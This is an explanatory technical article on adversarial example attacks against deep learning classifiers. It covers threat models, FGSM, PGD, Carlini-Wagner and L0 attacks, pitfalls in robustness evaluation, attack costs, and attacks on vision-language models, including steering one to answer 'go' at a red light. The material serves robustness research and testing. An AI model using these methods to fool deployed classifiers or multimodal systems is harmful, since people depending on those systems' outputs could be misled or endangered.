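# Adversarial Example Attacks on Deep Learning Classifiers and the Skill and Time They Take

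## What adversarial examples are and what an attack requires

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example by labelling a photograph as cat or truck, an email as spam or legitimate, or a file as malware or harmless. Deep learning classifiers use a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings come from training on labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that look almost identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

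How much adversarial examples matter in practice depends on who can make them, what access to the classifier an attacker needs, and how much skill and time the attack takes.

### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each feature of an email and compared the total with a threshold. Spammers kept their totals below the threshold by disguising words that counted against them or inserting words typical of legitimate mail.

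In 2013 two groups independently used gradients (explained below) to do the same thing to more complex classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, and had to stay within a maximum distance of the original. They found the detectors easy to evade. Distance represented the attacker's effort, such as the number of words a spammer has to change, while Szegedy's group, which worked mainly on images, kept the distance short so that a person would not notice the change.

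### What a deep classifier computes

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and have a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so each picture is a list x of 3,072 numbers. The network's first layer multiplies these by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output, using its own weights. The last layer produces one score per class. The network then converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is its answer, f(x).

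Training uses a loss, J(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the network's answer is for an input x, where θ stands for all the weights and y for the correct class. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

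An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gradient has 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, each giving how quickly the loss rises or falls as that value changes. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the weight gradient used in training, so anyone equipped to train a network already has the main tool for attacking it. Shifting every colour value slightly in the direction that raises the loss usually lowers the probability of the correct class.

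### The formal definition

Let x be an input that the classifier gets right, with true class y. A perturbation δ turns it into an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x + δ must still be a valid input. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under some norm, a rule for boiling many small changes down to one number. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe the usual ones. L0 counts the values that differ, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. Take a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 100 on a scale from 0 to 255:

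| Pixels after the change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 92, 108, 92 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 140, 100, 100, 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

An L∞ budget of 8 permits only the upper change, and an L0 budget of 1 only the lower one.

Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why the common budget is written as 8/255. This budget lets each colour value change by at most eight of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values in a small picture may change at once. Each can take 17 whole-number levels (fewer near 0 or 255), so the picture has roughly 10^3780 permitted versions.

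*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy, the standard measure of success, as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can check every such perturbation, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack may cause errors on some of those images. A robust accuracy therefore means very little unless it is quoted with its norm, budget and attack. One standard network examined in the paper classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%.

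### Why adversarial examples exist

The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. The digits were barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. It remains to be explained why such damaging directions exist.

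*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, the sum of each input value times its weight, to show how small changes can add up to a large effect. Raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε increases the score by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of the weights. Larger images have more input values, so the score can move further even though the limit on each change stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by less than 2m if the weights are all about equally large.

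Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is enough to make the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They made one network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits by taking a single step along the sign of the loss gradient, changing each pixel by at most 0.25.

Later evidence suggests that this explanation is not literally true. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that networks are less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than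 single-step attacks, which would be hard to explain if the networks were linear. A weaker form of the claim that small changes add up is probably still right, since single-step attacks often succeed, but it doesn't explain why training produces such vulnerable weights.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exist because the data contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks learn fragile features along with robust ones.

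In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. The researchers trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. With the new classes chosen at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. When each original class always received the same wrong label, so that relying on the visible content would give wrong answers on the test images, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. This also helps to explain transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another,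 since separately trained models can learn the same fragile features.

Ilyas and colleagues did not exclude other causes, and some do seem to exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether examples made against the original also shifted the copies' outputs. When the copies barely reacted, the researchers concluded that the attack had exploited a quirk specific to the original network, and they called the example an adversarial bug. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful examples against a standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Against an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%. The fragile-features account therefore seems to explain nearly all successful examples in one common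 test setting and considerably fewer in others.

Newer proposals look for more basic causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so many small disturbances can add up to a large false signal. In toy models, changing the amount of packing changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the packing. In a real image network, they showed only that robust training was associated with less packing, which they measured indirectly. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural photographs of that class. This would put almost any image close to every class. Both groups say that the field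 has reached no consensus, and no theory yet lets a tester certify a network just by inspecting it. Some networks come with mathematical guarantees, but for the rest, the evidence of robustness is that capable people attacked them and failed.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the top label. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the range between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. They consider black-box attacks the most practical and justify white-box testing as a way to measure the worst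 case.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask for more detail than this, including where the attacker's input comes from and who moves first. One of their cases is an automated system that looks for pirated streams of a pay-per-view boxing match and shuts them down. A threat model for it could read:

- Goal: keep the pirate stream online until the fight ends. The attack is untargeted, as any result other than "match" will do.
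- Knowledge: no weights and no training data. The attacker learns only whether a stream stays up.
- Starting point: the broadcast itself, which the attacker cannot choose.
- Permitted changes: anything the audience will tolerate, such as cropping, a wide border or re-filming a television screen.
- Order of play: the operator deploys the detector first, attackers probe it, and the operator can retrain it before the next fight.
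- Attempts: a handful, if each blocked stream costs an account. The operator should check this assumption against its own rules.

The list includes no limit on pixel changes. The viewers are on the attacker's side and do not mind visible alterations, and a simple crop would exceed an L∞ limit of 8/255 many times over.

### Why researchers use small norms anyway

A norm is easy to compute and lets researchers compare results from different papers under one rule. If they assume that every image within ε of a cat picture counts as a cat, they also don't have to look at the altered images to label them. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow's group meant this norm-based setup as a toy problem whose solution might generalise.

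Lp distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look to people, because images that look alike can be far apart and images that look different can be close. Sharif and colleagues give examples of slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 pictures that look much the same to a person, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ. In their online studies with 399 participants, they also found that a small L0 change can alter what a picture shows. Hand-made edits to an average of 4.48% of the pixels in MNIST digits cut people's accuracy from 95% to 3%. On CIFAR-10, changes within an L∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, cut accuracy from 91% to 36%.

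The stronger objection is that real attackers have no reason to obey the rule. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to an input they had not chosen, and found no compelling case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also tested an MNIST defence that nobody had yet broken under its L∞ rules, by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error. Goodfellow, a co-author, added a note defending small-norm work as basic research that may still prove relevant to security.

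Small-norm results are still useful as evidence of weakness. A classifier that fails at 8/255 will also fail against an attacker with the same access and more freedom, but passing is no evidence that it can withstand crops, lines or stickers.

### What an attack costs

Distance is therefore a weak proxy for attacker effort, and it is better to record the effort itself. Later sections use these components:

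| Component | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gradient steps, processor hours | 100 steps per image in the tests by Crawford and colleagues |
| Queries | Inputs submitted to the target, and any limit or ban | A median of six for the random lines of Gilmer and colleagues |
| Equipment | Hardware, software, physical materials | Photo-editing software in the L0 study by Sharif and colleagues |
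| Knowledge of the target | Weights, architecture, training data, input features | Features and classifier type, but no weights, in one scenario of Biggio and colleagues |
| Expertise | Training and experience needed | Apparently none for the people who fooled a hot-dog recognition app in examples gathered by Gilmer and colleagues |
| Working time | Hours to develop the attack, and hours for each further use | Hand editing slow enough that Sharif and colleagues stopped at 75 images |

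Attackers can often substitute one component for another. Someone without the weights can query the target instead, or train a surrogate model on similar data and develop the attack on that, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013. Estimates of working time need care because the first success against a new defence may take an expert weeks, after which anyone with the code can repeat it in minutes.

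## Building an attack when the model's weights are available

For someone who has a classifier's weights, making an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of such attacks and sorted them into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, look for the highest loss within a chosen perturbation budget ε. Minimum-norm attacks, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that causes an error.

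### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST digits:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the attacker keeps only the sign of each number. Every colour value then moves by exactly ε, up where the sign is positive and down where it is negative. The attacker clips any value outside the valid range from 0 to 1. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the class they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

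Keeping only the sign of the gradient makes sense under an L∞ budget because each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. Using less than the full ε gains nothing, so a value with a tiny gradient should move as far as one with a large gradient.

### A linear example by hand

Suppose a program scores a small colour picture by multiplying each of its 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". One cat picture scores 0.5. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so to get the picture labelled "dog", the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one.

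With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314. All 3,072 changes together lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, so the program outputs "dog".

Now suppose the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change by tossing a coin. Each change still moves the score by 0.000314, but up or down at random. The sum of n independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, has variance n, so its typical size is √n. With 3,072 values, √n is about 55.4, and the score typically moves by 55.4 × 0.000314 = 0.017. Random noise would have to move the score nearly 29 times that far to change the classification from cat to dog, which in practice never happens.

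The aligned changes are therefore about 55 times as effective as the random ones, because 3,072 divided by √3,072 is √3,072. This ratio does not depend on ε or the size of the weights, but it grows with the size of the picture and is about 518 for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels.

The same scorer also shows what the choice of norm does:

| Norm | Best use of the budget on a linear scorer | Smallest change that turns the cat into a dog |
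|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Change every value by the full allowance | Just over 0.0163 per value, or 4.2 of 255 levels |
| L2 | Change each value in proportion to its weight | Total length just over 0.90 |
| L0 | Push a few values all the way to 0 or 1 | 101 values, if all of them start at 0.5 |

FGSM finds the worst possible change for a linear model that separates two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

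In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that helps the attack at first may stop helping partway. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3, which sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. When any wrong answer counted, a single step succeeded on every picture, with an average change of 0.004, about one of the 255 levels. When they picked the wrong class at random beforehand, a single step of any size reached it in only 2% of cases, while many small steps reached it in 99%.

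### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give this update rule for the L∞ norm:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget after each step. The full procedure is:

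1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Set any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit, and clip everything to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, keeping the best picture found.
6. If the classifier still answers correctly, restart from a new random point.

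For example, a red value of 120 with a budget of 8 levels can rise to at most 128. Suppose it starts at a random 123 and moves by α = 2 per step. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which would let it decrease. FGSM is the special case with one step, α = ε and no random start.

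Attacks use random starts and restarts because the loss has many local peaks, and each climb ends at a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures. The peaks were far apart but nearly all the same height, and the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

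This is good evidence that restarts add little on networks like theirs. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because they measured only the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability), and on some networks that loss gives the attacker almost no useful gradient.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that made networks extremely confident and had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on every picture they tried.

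For the L2 norm and a chosen target class t, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The Z values are logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. To calculate g, the attacker subtracts the target's logit from the highest of the others. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and the target "dog" has 6, g is 3, and it falls to 0 when "dog" catches up. The number κ sets the largest lead that the search rewards. At κ = 0 the search stops at the boundary between the classes, and at κ = 5 it continues until "dog" leads by 5.

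The constant c sets how heavily failing to change the answer counts against changing the picture. With the linear scorer, moving the picture a distance d straight towards the boundary lowers the score by 0.554d, because the weights have an L2 length of 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.554. Until the answer changes, the attacker minimises d² + c(0.5 − 0.554d), which is lowest at d = 0.277c. The boundary lies at d = 0.90, so c must be at least 3.3. With c = 2 the search settles at d = 0.55, where the score is still 0.19 and the answer is still "cat". Any larger c would work equally well in theory, but in practice a very large c makes the first steps reduce g however far they move the picture, and the attack ends up with a bigger change than it needed.

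Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always worked but made larger changes. They therefore used binary search to look for the smallest c that worked, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. That was usually more than they needed, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result 92% of the time.

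Clipping can interfere with an optimiser like Adam, which uses information from earlier steps. The attack avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising w instead of the pixel value.

The choice of loss made the largest difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, and the best needed changes only about a third as large as the worst, which was cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy towards the target was about half a million times smaller at the original picture than at the nearest adversarial example, so a weight c on the loss that is large enough to start the search is far too large near the adversarial example.

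Defensive distillation made this worse by inflating the logits. On one network, their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. Converting logits to probabilities involves exponentials, so if one class leads by 110, the others get a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and an attacker who follows it makes no progress. The logits still vary normally, so an attack that uses them directly succeeds. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Changing the loss does not defeat every form.

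Image files store whole levels from 0 to 255, so saving an adversarial image rounds its pixel values, which can undo a change that only just crossed the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner round the picture and, if that spoils the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested an attack that produced examples right on the boundary, and many reverted to the correct class once saved as 8-bit files. As more effort went into bringing the examples closer to the original pictures, the classifier's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. An attacker who needs the saved file to work can aim past the boundary, for example with a larger κ.

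The method also needs adapting for other norms. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so plain gradient descent shrinks one value while another grows, and alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it.

### Changing only a few pixels

L0 attacks pose a different problem because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presented an early solution, the saliency-map attack (JSMA). The attacker computes how each input value affects each class, then ranks the values by how much they raise the target class while lowering the others. They change the highest-ranked values and recompute the ranking, repeating until the model's answer changes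 or too many pixels have changed. On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen class 97% of the time, changing about 4% of the pixels (some 32 of 784) and taking less than a second per digit.

The saliency-map attack doesn't scale well. The version that Carlini and Wagner tested looks for the best pair of values at each step, and a 299-by-299 colour picture has about 72 billion ordered pairs. Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least and repeats until the L2 attack fails. For randomly chosen targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the saliency-map attack. The best L0 attack in the tests by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero, uses about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps.

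### Settings that make an attack fail

An attacker who picks a bad setting fails and tries again, but a tester who makes the same mistake reports a robust accuracy that is too high, and the mistake cannot be detected from that figure alone. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways gradient attacks go wrong and gives an automatic check for each.

**Step size.** Ten steps of half a level each can move a value by at most five levels, so such an attack cannot cross a range of 16 levels. A step of 16 levels moves each value from one edge of that range to the other. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses α = ε/4 with 50 steps and 10 restarts. At a budget of 8 levels, a value can then cross its whole range in eight steps, leaving 42 to adjust as the gradient changes.

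Shrinking the steps during the attack is usually better still. None of the top-ranked attacks in *AttackBench* uses a fixed step size. Auto-PGD, from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, chooses the step size automatically, which prevents many of the failures of ordinary PGD. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists Auto-PGD's momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, as another difference from ordinary PGD.

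**Number of steps.** Pintor and colleagues point to two published defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD, too few for a reliable result. They check for this by recording the best loss so far at each step. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the attack had not finished. This check is a better guide than any standard number of steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the usual 100 steps to 40 to save computation, on the grounds that vulnerable pictures tend to fail early and extra steps rarely break the others. That may well be true of the models it covers, but a tester with a new model should check whether 40 steps are enough.

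**Loss.** Cinà and colleagues score an attack at 100% if, for every picture, it matches the smallest change found by any attack they tested. On ImageNet, under L∞, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The notable difference they found between the two was the default loss. The original uses cross-entropy, and the other version uses a loss built from the gaps between logits.

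A useful way to test an attack is to remove the budget, the limit on how much it can change a picture. The permitted pictures then include real examples of every other class, so a working attack should always succeed. If it doesn't, Pintor and colleagues conclude that the search is stuck, and the result at a budget of 8/255 is not evidence that the model is robust.

### What the computation costs

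An attack's computation can be counted in pairs of passes through the model, a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. FGSM takes one pair. PGD takes one pair per step in each restart, so 50 steps with 10 restarts take 500 pairs. The Carlini-Wagner search with its original settings runs 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, which takes 200,000 pairs.

*Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on faster training, reports timings that can be used to roughly estimate how long each attack step takes. The timings are for training a ResNet-50, a medium-sized image network, on a single RTX 4090D, a consumer graphics card. One pass through the training data took 19.25 seconds normally and 123.85 seconds when the software first attacked every picture with 20 steps of PGD. The attack added 104.6 seconds, or 5.2 seconds per step. Assuming 50,000 training pictures, the size of CIFAR-10's training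 set, that is about 0.1 milliseconds per picture per step.

| Attack | Pairs of passes per picture | Time per picture | Time for 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 second |
| PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | 500 | 0.05 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner, original settings | 200,000 | 21 seconds | 58 hours |

These times assume that the card processes many pictures at once. A single picture leaves most of the card idle. On an older V100 card, Cinà and colleagues measured about 282 seconds for 1,000 steps of PGD on a batch of 128 pictures, or 2.2 seconds per picture, but 10 seconds for a picture processed alone. Larger networks also take longer.

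Computation is hardly an obstacle for an attacker in any of these cases. Even in 2016, Carlini and Wagner found that no attack took more than a few minutes per picture. Attackers can also stop as soon as they succeed. Testers need more computation, since they must run every step and every restart on each picture the classifier still gets right before counting it as robust.

Comparing attacks by step count is unfair because some implementations do extra computation in each step. Cinà and colleagues found versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack that run two backward passes per step when one would be enough. They count passes instead of steps and stop every attack at 2,000 passes.

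### What attack libraries do for the user

Few people write these attacks from scratch. Open-source libraries such as Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) generate adversarial examples from a trained model and some labelled pictures. They compute the gradients, apply the projection and run the inner searches. For the FGSM function in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the user supplies little more than ε and, optionally, the valid range of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that, for the Carlini-Wagner attack, ART runs the binary search over c and adjusts the step size by repeated halving and doubling. The user sets the maximum number of iterations, halvings and doublings. ART stops the search when c passes an upper bound, so a reported failure may only mean that the search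 ended too soon.

Implementations of the same attack can behave differently. ART's version of Auto-PGD used five random starts by default, while the original used one. *AttackBench* capped the number of passes, and the extra starts used them up. The attack's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The extra starts would not have caused this drop without the cap. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, for instance when a batch contained a particular label.

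Pintor and colleagues found an error that causes no crash, and so is harder to notice, in the PGD code of all four libraries named above. The code returned the last picture of the search even when that picture failed to fool the classifier and an earlier one had succeeded. The test then counted a successful attack as a failure. A small wrapper that saves the best picture so far fixes this, and anyone who relies on a library should check that it has one.

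The user also has to get the units right. If a network expects values from 0 to 255 and the user enters ε = 0.031, the attack can change each value by only 3% of a single level, and almost any classifier will look robust. Many networks rescale their inputs before the first layer, and applying the budget after this rescaling instead of before it causes the same kind of error. The user also has to judge whether an L∞ budget of 8/255 is relevant to what a real attacker may change, since no library can be used to determine that.

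### Models that take both images and text

The same optimisation works on newer models that combine vision and language, and usually only the loss changes. CLIP, a widely used example, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. It classifies a picture by finding the caption with the most similar embedding. The targeted attack in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore looks for the picture within ε of the original whose embedding is most similar to that of the attacker's chosen text. Researchers also still use similar test settings. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses PGD with 10 and 100 steps at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, as well as a Carlini-Wagner attack, and *PDA* (2026) uses PGD at 2/255 to 8/255.

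Other models answer in free text, which they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* treats such a model as a classifier with one class per token. In its example, PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, is given an image of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The loss is the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "go". After four steps of PGD, the logit for "stop" was still higher, at 13.1 compared with 11.8 for "go". After eight steps, "go" was higher, at 13.3 compared with 9.1, and after 20 steps the logits were 13.7 for "go" and 5.6 for "stop". The same method could make the model answer "eject", which a developer expecting only "stop" or "go" may not have planned for.

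Running gradients through a whole language model takes a lot of computation, and attackers can often avoid it. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings and holds between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in the models they tested. Their targeted attacks moved the picture's embedding towards that of a second, randomly chosen photograph, and their untargeted attacks moved it as far as possible from where it began. Each attack ran for 50 steps. They then used another language model to compare the attacked model's descriptions and judge whether the attack had worked.

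| Model | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

An ε of 0.05 is about 13 pixel levels, more than the usual 8, and a judge that is strict about small differences in wording would inflate the untargeted figures. Even so, making a model describe an image wrongly is clearly much easier than making it give a chosen description. The low targeted figures for Phi-3.5 are poor evidence that it is robust. Every change that fits in a budget of 0.05 also fits in one of 0.20, yet quadrupling the budget did not help at all. This suggests that the search limited the attack, perhaps because of its loss or its 50 steps, and that a better attack might succeed much more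 often.

On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, an attack on Qwen's encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. Each step of the encoder attack took about 2 seconds, nearly 20,000 times as long as a step on the small classifier above, but anyone who can rent one such card for a few minutes can still run it.

Testers often save time and memory on these large models by storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) does for PGD on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. This can weaken the attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found attacks significantly stronger in 32-bit arithmetic and used it for all its evaluations. One likely reason is that tiny probabilities, and the gradients that depend on them, round to zero in 16 bits once the highest logit leads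 by 18, compared with more than 100 in 32 bits.

Attacking the encoder alone also means the attacker needs to know less about the system. Zini and colleagues point out that someone could prepare pictures using a public encoder and then attack any system built on it, even if the rest of that system is private. Their experiments covered only open models.

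## Attacking a model that can only be queried or imitated

Companies that sell access to a classifier usually keep its weights private, so an attacker cannot compute gradients through it. They can attack a similar model instead, or send altered pictures to the target and learn from its answers. The choice depends on what they can get hold of:

| What the attacker has | Type of attack | Basic idea |
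|---|---|---|
| A surrogate model for the same task | Transfer | Attack the surrogate and submit the result to the target |
| The target's probability or score for each class | Score-based | Change the picture and see how the scores move |
| Only the target's chosen label | Decision-based | Start from a misclassified picture and bring it closer to the original |

Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks. The best score-based attack and the best decision-based attack both used a surrogate to choose which changes to try.

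### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on the surrogate and sends the resulting image to the target. This takes no test queries, which matters if the attacker loses an account with every failed attempt.

The easiest way to get a surrogate is to download a public model for the same task. Otherwise the attacker has to train one, either on similar data or on pictures that the target has labelled. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) noted in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that one method of this kind, which generated its own training pictures, worked on simple data such as MNIST but had not yet been shown to work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

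An example made on one surrogate may exploit a quirk of that network, like the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found. Attackers therefore often use an ensemble of surrogates. For example, they average the networks' logits and follow the gradient of the loss on that average. A change that works on only one network is then less likely to survive the search than a change that works on all of them. The best pair of methods that Zheng and colleagues tested combined an ensemble with SIA, which applies many different transformations to the picture during the attack. In an untargeted L∞ attack on ImageNet, this pair fooled the target models 78.5% of the time on average.

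Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for any picture, and an untargeted example works if the target model outputs any of them, even if the surrogate's output was a different one. A targeted example has to produce one particular class in a model whose boundaries the attacker has not seen. The surrogate's gradient is only a rough guide to those boundaries, and reaching a chosen class seems to require an accurate one. As the previous section described, targeted attacks are also harder than untargeted ones when the attacker has the weights but takes only a single step.

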